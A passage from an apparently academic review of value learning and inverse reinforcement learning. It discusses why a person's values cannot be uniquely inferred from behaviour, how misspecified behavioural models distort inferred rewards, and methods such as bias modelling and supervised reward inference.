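These reasons show that the sensible split is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest alternative. Human behaviour is very complex, and the shortest program for it might work by computing what the person values and then planning imperfectly. In that case, the degenerate splits, which contain a program for the policy, would effectively contain the sensible split plus some extra instructions. The sensible split also carries information about mistakes that the policy lacks, but this is not enough to support the conjecture, because any particular way of generating a policy, including the shortest, carries some information that the policy does not.

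The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws. They could instead leave the initial conditions empty and have a single law that lists everything that ever happens, or write the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. If the existence of such splits discredited Occam's razor for human values, it would seem to discredit it for physics too.

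However, this problem differs from physics in two ways. Physicists use simplicity mainly to predict what they have not yet observed, whereas the learner here can already predict everything the person will do. There is also good reason to think that the world follows fairly simple laws, but it is much less clear that the brain contains a reward function and a separate planner. The shortest program for behaviour may therefore have many parts that correspond to neither. Christiano likewise suspects that cognitive scientists would eventually reply that the question was not well defined.

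Physics and value learning also differ in how much reversed explanations matter. A physicist can insert a pair of minus signs into the laws without changing any prediction, so choosing the wrong version does no harm. In value learning, the two versions imply opposite actions. Occam's razor gives little guidance, because a program that stores costs and minimises them is about as short as one that stores rewards and maximises them. Even if the shortest program for a person's behaviour contained a list of numbers and a search over them, its length would not show whether the person wants the high numbers or the low ones.

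A learner could assume that people tend to pursue what they value. This excludes the anti-greedy and reversed splits, but not the greedy split, under which the person pursues their values perfectly. Excluding the greedy split requires assuming that some behaviour is mistaken, and then identifying which behaviour. If the designers added enough such assumptions, they would be specifying the sensible split by hand.

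The conjecture therefore remains open, and the size of the bit counts is still unknown. One NIPS reviewer of the submitted version objected that the constant in the theorems could be large, in which case "among the simplest" would cover a vast number of programs. The reviewer also thought at first that the paper had not supported its assumption that the sensible split is complex, but found the assumption convincing after the authors' response.

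Simplicity can still help the learner choose between explanations once it has narrowed them to sensible ones. Suppose someone says they care about the poor but gives little, and only when other people are watching. They could care but be forgetful and bad at judging charities, or they could want to look generous. Many people would prefer the second explanation because it needs fewer assumptions.

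### How people read each other

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people routinely infer others' goals even from actions that fail, and so can step in to help. For example, if someone reaches for a jar on a high shelf and knocks it to the floor, onlookers assume that the person wanted the jar and knocked it down by accident.

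Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern which values are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They compare the assumptions to social skills, which seem simple to people but are very hard to express as an algorithm. They hope that a small set of such assumptions would allow a learner to infer the rest from data. Some methods already start by assuming near-rationality and adjust that assumption to fit behaviour.

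Philosophers of language reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who has to work out a completely unknown language from the speaker's behaviour and surroundings. Quine argued that no translation would be uniquely correct. His student Donald Davidson developed the scenario into what he called radical interpretation, in which the interpreter has to work out the speaker's beliefs and meanings together.

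*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) states the problem in its most general form. Suppose we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system but nothing about his mind, and must derive what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis asks which constraints make the physical facts determine the mental ones, and to what extent, rather than how anyone could find this out in practice.

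Two of Lewis's six constraints are directly relevant to the cake example. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis takes this to mean that Karl chooses an action with the highest expected utility. The Principle of Charity requires an interpreter to represent Karl as "believing what he ought to believe, and desiring what he ought to desire". Lewis accepts that "ought" here means ought in our opinion. In a more careful version that allows for Karl's history, the interpreter should expect him to share our basic values and ways of reasoning, but also to have the errors and tastes we would have acquired in his place, such as a liking for raw eel.

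The Rationalization Principle excludes the anti-greedy split, because eating a cake one hates is not the best action by one's own values. It does not clearly exclude the other two. If Karl is indifferent to everything, eating the cake is as good as any other action. Under the greedy split, he values exactly what he does, so his choice is always optimal. Charity excludes both, because we do not think a person ought to care about nothing or to value every habit for its own sake. Charity therefore plays the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

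In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence who interpret the same person charitably will reach three different interpretations. A machine's interpretation would likewise depend on whose values its designers used as the standard. Assuming that other people want roughly what we want is also least reliable for people whose values really are unusual.

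### Evidence from inside the brain

A learner might do better if it could see how a person reaches a decision as well as what they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Her full house loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold or call, either of which ends the hand, and she calls.

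Two exactly opposite reward functions explain Alice's call. She may want money and be calling to win, having judged from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, in which case she has judged from his confidence that he holds the tens, and she calls to lose.

If Alice were a program, reading her code could settle the question, because the two possible versions would reach the same action by different steps. One would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half.

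But this evidence is useful only if an observer can tell what the internal steps mean. The program has variables with names like "probability of winning", but a brain has no such labels, so an observer who finds a pattern of activity must still decide whether it represents a chance of winning, a fear of losing or something else. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore think internal evidence may help, but only with further assumptions. Lewis's example supports this, since an interpreter who knew every physical fact about Karl's brain would still need the principle of charity.

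One could also watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. If she calls when she is certain to lose, she probably does not want the money. People would normally find out this way, and it works because we assume she acts on what she knows.

### Beliefs that look like values

The two explanations of Alice's call differ in what she believes as well as in what she wants. This confusion can arise even when the learner knows the decision rule. Suppose a person maximises expected value and will pay up to 1 for a ticket that wins a prize if their train is late. They may think that the train is late half the time and value the prize at 2, or think that it is late a quarter of the time and value the prize at 4:

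½ × 2 = ¼ × 4 = 1

A learner can infer only the product of belief and value from the price. If it can give the person the prize outright, it needs to know the value separately. If it could give them something worth 3 instead, it should do so in the first case but not in the second.

Decisions over time involve more unknowns. In the home-and-shop example, the learner gets two numbers from behaviour but would now have to infer four rewards, four beliefs about where each action leads and a discount rate. Rawat and Rust conclude that rewards, beliefs and discount rate together are only partially identified unless the researcher adds restrictions.

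The most common restriction in economics is rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The researcher can then estimate the probabilities from data and treat them as the person's beliefs. If the assumption is false, the error distorts the estimated values. Suppose a bus reaches the shop half the time, but the person thinks it does so only a quarter of the time and values getting there at 4. A learner that assumes rational expectations will infer a value of 2, which is half of what a reliable bus would be worth to the person. Rawat and Rust warn that methods which learn directly from recorded steps, without an explicit model of the environment, make the same assumption implicitly.

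The opposite approach is to treat the values as known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Axel Anderson, Rust and others assume that a server values winning a game at 1 and losing it at 0. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they can then use the directions in which a player serves at each score to infer how likely the player thinks each serve is to succeed. They attribute the players' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. The assumption about values is plausible in professional sport, but a player who was saving energy for the next set could appear to have misjudged their serve.

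When neither is known, an experimenter can sometimes vary one while holding the other fixed. They could offer the holder of the train ticket the same prize on the spin of a wheel with known odds. If the person finds the ticket exactly as good as a one-in-four chance on the wheel, they believe the ticket has a one-in-four chance of winning, and the prize is worth 4 to them. This works only if they accept the stated odds and the prize is worth the same to them whether or not the train is late. An umbrella, for example, might be worth more to them when the train is late, if rain is the usual cause of delays.

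The method also requires the person and the experimenter to understand each other. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain that Davidson rejected a version of it because a radical interpreter cannot describe a bet to someone whose language they do not yet know. Davidson and Lewis turned instead to a theorem by Ethan Bolker, which derives degrees of belief and desire from a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy certain axioms.

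Bolker's theorem determines a person's beliefs and desires uniquely only if the desires have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Otherwise, different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same preferences. For example, someone who thinks good and bad news equally likely, and values them at 1 and −1, has the same preferences as someone who gives good news a probability of three quarters and values the two at ⅔ and −2. The average value is 0 in both cases, and a similar adjustment preserves the whole ranking when there are more possibilities. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theory of this kind either leaves the interpretation undetermined, does not apply to ordinary people, or requires information that the interpreter cannot have.

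Observing someone in several environments helps when only their rewards are unknown, but it is less reliable when their beliefs may be wrong. Suppose an experimenter opens a shortcut in Amin and Singh's maze and the person does not notice. They will keep taking the old route, and a learner that assumes they know about the shortcut may infer that they value something along the way.

A person can also have accurate beliefs and still plan badly. Rawat and Rust find relatively little research on how to tell whether a suboptimal choice comes from mistaken beliefs or from an inability to optimise. The right help depends on which it is. Someone who stays at home because they think the fridge is full needs to be told it is empty. If they already know and keep putting off going shopping, telling them will achieve little, and a grocery delivery might be more welcome.

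## How a wrong behavioural model distorts the inferred values

Any behavioural model of a real person will be at least slightly wrong, so value learning depends on Hadamard's third condition, stability, which here means that small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. Without stability, a learner could predict someone's behaviour almost perfectly and still get their values badly wrong.

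### What counts as robust

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the behavioural model and the real decision rule as two functions, f and g, that each turn a reward function into a policy. If the person's true reward function is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*). It then looks for a reward function R′ that would produce this policy if its model were right:

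f(R′) = g(R*)

The model is misspecified if f and g differ. It is robust to the misspecification if the difference does no harm:

f(R₁) = g(R₂) always implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent

Two further conditions apply. The learner must infer an equivalent reward function when its model is correct. The model must also be able to produce every policy that the real rule produces, because otherwise the learner could observe behaviour that is impossible under its model.

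"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same best policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way. The results differ between the three standard models:

| Behavioural model | Errors that preserve the ranking of policies | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Only a wrong β | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
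| Causal entropy | Only a wrong weight on randomness | A wrong weight, and others with no simple description |
| Optimal | None | None |

A wrong β is harmless here because Boltzmann-rational choices depend only on β multiplied by Q. Someone with β = 3 behaves exactly like someone with β = 1 whose rewards are three times as large. A learner that confuses the two still ranks the rewards correctly, though it gets their scale wrong. The scale would matter if the learner had to weigh one person's interests against another's.

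If the person instead makes mistakes at a fixed rate of 5 per cent, a learner that assumes β = 1 will find the best policy but infer that the better action is always worth about 2.9 more.

The optimality model assumes that every action the person takes is one of the best available, so if the grocery shopper carelessly stays at home for an hour, the learner infers that staying is as good as walking.

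### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

The learner also has to assume a discount rate and a transition function. Skalse and Abate prove that a behavioural model is not robust to a wrong discount rate if potential shaping of the reward leaves its predictions unchanged, and that it is not robust to a wrong transition function if redistribution of the reward leaves them unchanged. All three standard models have both weaknesses. This matters in practice because published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

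In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount rate is not guaranteed to give a nearly correct ranking. They had presumed a year earlier that it would.

The grocery shopper shows why. This person has a discount rate of 0.5 and β = 1, and walks in 73 per cent of hours from either place. Suppose the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.6. Both of these reward functions then fit the behaviour perfectly:

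| Step | True reward | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Walk from home to the shop | 3 | 3.5 | −12 |
| Stay at the shop | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Walk from the shop to home | 0 | −0.5 | 20 |

Suppose someone uses the inferred rewards with the correct discount rate of 0.5. Under the first fit, "always walk" is still the best policy. Under the second, it returns about −2.7, while staying at home returns −2, so the person would stay at home and actually get 2 when 4 was possible. The two fits differ by potential shaping with a factor of 0.6, which cancels only if the future is also discounted at 0.6.

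The error matters when the inferred values are used under other conditions. A learner that kept using 0.6 in the same two places would do no harm with either fit, because it would recommend what the person already does most often, which imitation would also achieve.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the effect of a wrong transition function with a grid whose floor is slippery, so that a step to the right leads right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right, diagonals included, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 per step to the right, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. If both also reverse these signs for movements to the left, they produce identical behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first rewards going right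 and the second rewards going left. A learner that wrongly assumed the floor was dry would conclude that the person wants to go right on dry floors, when they may want the opposite.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Measuring the size of such errors requires a measure of distance between reward functions. The straight-line distance between their lists of rewards works badly because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose someone picks a thriller, a documentary or ironing every evening, and values them at 3, 2 and 1. Values of 30, 20 and 10 give the same ranking, but the two lists are about 34 apart. The lists 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 are only about 0.03 apart, even though they give opposite rankings.

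Skalse, Farnik and colleagues developed an alternative in *STARC* (2023), whose title is short for "standardised reward comparison". The version that Skalse and Abate use has three steps:

1. Among all the reward functions that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared rewards. In the film example this amounts to subtracting the average, which gives 1, 0 and −1.
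2. Divide by the length, which gives about 0.71, 0 and −0.71.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the results for the two functions.

If s(R) is the result of the first two steps, then

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

As in Skalse and Abate's results on transfer, a distance of 0 means identical rankings of policies, and 1 means opposite rankings. Swapping the values of the documentary and the ironing gives a distance of 0.5. So does replacing all three values with the same number, which represents the person as indifferent to everything.

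The measure also limits regret. For some constant U that does not depend on the reward functions,

regret ≤ U × (return of the best policy − return of the worst) × d

The distance between the true and the inferred reward function bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, so that regret is low if and only if the distance is small. Any error in the discount rate or the transition function, however small, can raise this distance to 0.5.

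### When small changes in behaviour are safe

A behavioural model can also be slightly wrong in a more general way, by predicting a policy that is always close to the person's real one. Skalse and Abate prove exactly when this is safe. Suppose the learner can tolerate a distance of ε between reward functions, and the predicted policy is never more than δ from the real one. The error in the inferred values then stays within ε if and only if

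d(R₁, R₂) > ε always implies that the policies f(R₁) and f(R₂) are more than δ apart

Reward functions that are far apart have to produce policies that are far apart. If two very different reward functions produced nearly the same policy, a tiny error in the behavioural model could make the learner mistake one for the other.

Any model in which policies change continuously with rewards, including the Boltzmann-rational and causal-entropy models, fails this test for every ε below 1 and every δ above 0. The optimality model is not continuous, but it also fails, because even perfect data do not determine how the reward function ranks policies.

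The proof uses people who are almost indifferent. With β = 1, someone who values walking 0.01 more than staying walks in 50.25 per cent of hours, and someone who values it 0.01 less walks in 49.75 per cent. Their preferences are opposite, but an error of half a percentage point is enough to make one person look like the other.

Skalse and Abate do not find this example very worrying by itself, because the learner would misjudge a preference that hardly matters to the person, and the distance is large only because the second step of the calculation removes the scale. But excluding reward functions with small numbers does not repair the theorem. Adding the same large amount of potential shaping to both functions makes their numbers large without changing the choices.

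### Worst cases and built-in tendencies

All these theorems concern guarantees, and a single bad pair of reward functions can break a guarantee even if no learner would ever encounter that pair. As with transfer to new environments, small errors in the discount rate or transition function cause harm only with reward functions that contain extreme numbers.

Most learners have built-in tendencies, like a preference for small numbers or simple patterns, that steer them away from such functions. Skalse and Abate find that these tendencies make no difference under the strict definition, where two functions are either equivalent or not, because that definition already requires all the functions that fit to be equivalent. If the definition instead measures the distance between functions, a tendency to pick from the middle of the ambiguity set can reduce the learner's largest possible error by up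 to half.

Assumptions about the person alone do not help with a wrong discount rate or transition function either. For every reward function the person might have, however ordinary, there is a very different one that produces the same behaviour.

Combining the two is more promising. Suppose the true reward function belongs to a restricted set and the learner considers only that set. Attaching rewards only to states and actions rules out redistribution, as before, and allowing only functions that reward a single step rules out potential shaping. If the set contains the true function only with some probability, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. For example, if people's reward functions are simple with 95 per cent probability and the learner picks a simple one whenever one fits, a model that is robust for simple functions gives a good answer at least 95 per cent of the time.

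In the grocery shopper example, a correct restriction on the rewards helps a lot. If the learner knows that staying is worth 1 at home and 0 at the shop, only the first fit remains. The assumed discount rate can then rise from the true 0.5 to almost 0.8 while "always walk" remains the best policy under the inferred rewards. Above 0.8, the best policy under those rewards is to go to the shop and stay there, which has a regret of 1. But the restriction has to be true, and Skalse and Abate stress that this is not straightforward to ensure.

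### The case for stability

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They describe the reward function by parameters θ, and the learner chooses the θ that makes the observed behaviour most probable. They measure error as the squared straight-line distance between the inferred and true θ.

Here the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the model's error. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a choice's real probability to its predicted probability, averaged over the person's actual choices. If someone walks in 95 per cent of hours and the model predicts 73 per cent, the divergence is about 0.16.

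Their first theorem applies when actions can vary continuously. For any set of observations, there is then a decision rule that is arbitrarily close to the learner's model and makes those observations the most likely ones, yet the error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this rule by changing the model's probabilities for exactly the actions that the learner observed. Hong and colleagues think a model is unlikely to be wrong about exactly those actions in practice.

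The second theorem excludes it with two assumptions: a single setting of the parameters fits the data best, and both the model and the real decision rule are strongly log-concave. The latter means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become more attractive again as it rises further. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under these assumptions,

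average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average on the right covers the states the person actually visits. Halving the model's error halves the upper bound on the squared error in the inferred values.

For particular biases they also bound the divergence itself. If the person and the model differ only in their discount rates, γ* and γ′, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ′ − γ*| / ((1 − γ′)(1 − γ*))

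This bound can be very loose. For the grocery shopper with an assumed rate of 0.6, it gives 6, although a model that treated each choice as a coin toss would have a divergence of at most 0.69. The bound is useful mainly because it shows that the error shrinks to zero as the assumed rate approaches the real one.

The experiments tested realistic errors in the behavioural model. In three simulated grids, an agent could walk past lava to a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and 30 per cent of its moves went in the wrong direction. The agent either underestimated this risk or was short-sighted, but the learner assumed neither bias. In a second set of experiments, based on the game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the location of a landing pad from the flights of simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly. In both sets, when the errors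 in the model were small, so were the errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner started with a model of a near-perfect pilot. As the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation of the real players, the estimate of the landing pad's location steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to find, and its model moved directly towards the correct model. Researchers who improve a model of human behaviour without knowing the right answer may correct one bias that had been cancelling out another.

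Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters does not show whether two reward functions recommend similar behaviour, as the film example illustrates. They also object that the assumption of a single best fit is false in most real cases, and that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret, with no argument that it usually holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of this and describe a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity. They chose parameter distance because they wanted a result that did not depend on where the reward function would be used, and some environments can turn a tiny difference in rewards into a large loss.

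The two analyses are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume a single best fit, which rules out the potential shaping and redistribution behind Skalse and Abate's results on discount rates and dynamics. The analyses also measure errors near indifference differently. If a learner infers a preference of 0.01 against walking when the true preference is 0.01 in favour, the squared error used by Hong and colleagues is 0.0004, but the STARC error is the largest possible. The analyses therefore differ partly on which errors matter and partly on whether a learner can know enough in advance to make the answer unique. This is possible in a game with one unknown number, but nobody has shown how to do it for a person's values in general.

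### When biases help the learner

A bias in the person's behaviour is harmful only if the learner misreads it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including random mistakes, short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulations because an experimenter cannot choose a real person's biases, and has no independent record of the person's true reward function to compare with the inferred one.

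The experiments used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each. Three rewards were unknown, with four possible values each, so the learner had 64 candidate reward functions. It observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. When the learner knew the exact bias, every kind of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made the true reward function easier to find than perfectly rational behaviour did. After 30 steps, optimism at its best setting helped most. Many other settings of these biases, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

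A bias helps if it makes behaviour depend more on the person's values. In one grid, a rational agent always took a detour round a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted agent went for the smaller reward when it was worth something, and so revealed that it valued it. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions, where the driver had to merge into a lane and planned only a few steps ahead:

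| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability the learner gives to the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50 per cent |
| 5 | 44 per cent |
| 7 | 25 per cent |

The last figure is what random guessing would give. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they valued, while some who planned fewer steps ahead left the road to overtake because they cared a lot about speed.

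The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When it assumed the biased agents were Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted agent may take a small reward nearby because it does not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes the agent saw both will infer that the small reward is almost as good, and may become falsely certain.

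However, the model does not have to be perfect. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias was enough, even with the wrong strength. A learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a fixed planning horizon, also did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This supports the more optimistic view, at least for small problems where the learner has a short list of candidates that includes the correct one.

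### Mistaking the person's options

A learner with an accurate model of how someone chooses can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this error, and Skalse and Abate cite its finding that the consequences can be catastrophic.

Suppose taking the bus to the shop is worth 3 to someone, walking 2 and staying at home 1, with β = 1. The bus has stopped running, so the person walks in 73 per cent of hours and stays at home in the rest. A learner whose model excludes the bus will correctly infer that walking is worth 1 more than staying, and will have no evidence about the bus. But if its model still includes the bus as an option, the person appears to be choosing never to take it. To give the bus a probability of only 1 per cent, the learner has to infer that the bus is worth about 4.3 less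 than walking, when it is really worth 1 more. Further observations increase the error, because the learner treats every hour without a bus ride as more evidence that the person dislikes the bus.

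## Ways to separate values from mistakes

Researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone which of a person's actions are mistakes, so every method for separating mistakes from values adds other information. This information may be a description of a particular bias, tasks in which researchers already know what the person wants, or the person's own view of where they went wrong.

### Modelling particular biases

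The most direct method is to include suspected biases in the model of behaviour and infer their strength together with the person's values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried this with false beliefs and with a common inconsistency over time. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their minds and take the $100.

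A constant discount rate cannot produce this reversal. Hyperbolic discounting can, because it multiplies the value of something d steps away by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k measures how strongly the person discounts the future. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, which is less than $100. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 now, against $3.23 for $100 in 30 days.

In the paper's main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she would have gone to a closer branch of the same shop. For illustration, suppose that k = 1 and that a doughnut gives Alice 10 when she eats it and −6 one step later, while the café gives her 5 at each of those times. The café is then worth 10 in total and the doughnut 4, but their discounted values change as she walks:

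| Where Alice is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, four steps from the closer branch and seven from the café | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| On the way, one step from the other branch and three from the café | 3.00 | 2.25 |

Economists would call Alice naive because she does not foresee that her preference will change. A sophisticated planner with the same values predicts the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

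The learner starts with a prior over every combination of values, beliefs, discounting, planner type and random noise, and updates it by Bayes' rule. After seeing Alice's walk, it concludes that either her choices are probably very noisy or she is naive and values the café somewhat more than the doughnut. A naive Alice would have walked past the doughnut shop if she valued the café much more, and would not have set out for the café if she valued it less.

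The method can also reach a different conclusion from a simple count of choices. When an agent ate doughnuts on two trips out of three, the learner inferred a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, while a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them also thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so these people may have been evenly split, and the match is weak evidence for the method.

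In a more informative test, people who knew nothing about the walker's beliefs wrote down why they thought the walker had taken a particular route. For a walk like Alice's, they suggested that the walker did not know about the closer branch, preferred the second branch or gave in to temptation. The learner's three most probable explanations were the same. The people and the learner both ranked temptation as less likely than a false belief or an ordinary preference, because it explains the walk only for a narrow range of values.

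This method can find only the biases that its designers thought of. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

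### Learning the decision rule from data

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the decision rule. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which lets a learner combine evidence from many of them. That assumption does not rule out the reversed split between values and decision rule, so they added one of two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

In one version, the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks:

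1. It trains a neural network to predict the person's choices in those tasks from the layout and the known rewards.
2. It then keeps the network fixed. For each new task, it adjusts the rewards until the network's predictions match what the person did.

In the other version, the learner knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal:

1. It trains the network to imitate a simulated agent that plans perfectly.
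2. It uses this network to make a first estimate of the person's rewards.
3. It adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

The tests used simulated agents on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. There were six kinds of agent, including naive, short-sighted and overconfident ones, and each also had a noisy version. The learner saw 8,000 examples of an agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues then planned perfectly with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the highest possible true reward this earned, as a percentage:

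| Method | Average over all 12 agents | Optimal agent | Boltzmann-rational agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network trained on known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network that starts near optimal and adapts | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| The same without the near-optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
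| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the decision rule worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's planning errors outweighed the benefit of this flexibility, since an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent with the optimal agent. The averages are more favourable to the learned rules, because the exact planner did badly with several of the noisy agents. Its advantage therefore depended on having roughly the right behavioural model.

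How well a network predicts actions is a poor test of the values it infers. The network without a near-optimal start inferred almost useless rewards, even though it predicted the optimal agent's actions on new grids correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the near-optimal start.

Shah and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, because people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of problem. Someone who is overconfident when driving may be very cautious with money.

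### Training directly on known values

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) also starts from tasks with known rewards, but does not model the decision rule. One neural network turns recordings of behaviour into a summary of the task. A second uses this summary to predict the reward in a given state. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and true rewards.

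The behaviour therefore only has to be related to the person's goal in the same way during training and use, even if it is a bad attempt at the task. If everyone in the training data walked away from what they wanted, the network could learn to reverse the direction. It needs the known rewards to do this, because behaviour alone does not show whether people are walking towards what they want or away from it.

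One experiment used a simulated robot arm that circled a point on the opposite side of the table from its goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0 if it stayed as far from the goal as it started, and 1 if it reached the goal. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states for each, the average score was 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a robot trained on the true rewards. With only 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each, the average fell to 0.50. Methods that imitate the behaviour scored below zero.

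In a harder task, the robot had to pick up an object and put it at a destination. The recordings showed the arm reaching towards the destination without lifting anything. The method still scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true rewards. It also recovered nearly all the available reward for every kind of agent on the grids of Shah and colleagues.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the network's predictions approach the average reward given the observed behaviour. This average minimises expected squared error, but it need not match anyone's values. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people in the training data were like the grocery shopper and 20 per cent were like the walker, who behaves identically. The network would give a walk from home to the shop a reward of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, whichever of them it observed. The mix of people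 in the training data acts as the prior.

The method also failed when the labelled states did not cover everywhere the robot might go. The inferred rewards could then have false peaks in unlabelled states, and a robot trained on them sometimes settled there, which is another case of over-optimisation.

The larger difficulty is obtaining the labels. A simulator can supply the true reward for any state. Researchers can pay volunteers to reach a certain score in a game, and so know roughly what the volunteers want while playing, but they cannot assign someone a known set of values for choosing a career. A method trained on the game would work for career choices only if people made the same kinds of mistakes in both.

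### Decisions that reveal more

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that decisions made under uncertainty can be especially informative about a person's values. For example, no official would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, so the decision not to quarantine reveals nothing about how the official weighs public health against freedom of movement. The official's decision about a traveller who has some symptoms and no test result reveals more.

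Their main example is a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and no treatment has an expected cost of q(1 − c). The doctor should treat the patient when the first is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

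q ≥ c

The doctor's values therefore appear as a threshold, the probability of a heart attack at which the doctor starts to treat. A doctor whose threshold is 20 per cent considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, since 0.8/0.2 = 4.

To find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

log(2/δ) / (p·ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases close to the threshold are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If close cases are a tenth as common, about 740 are needed. If every case is clear, p is zero and no number of observations is enough.

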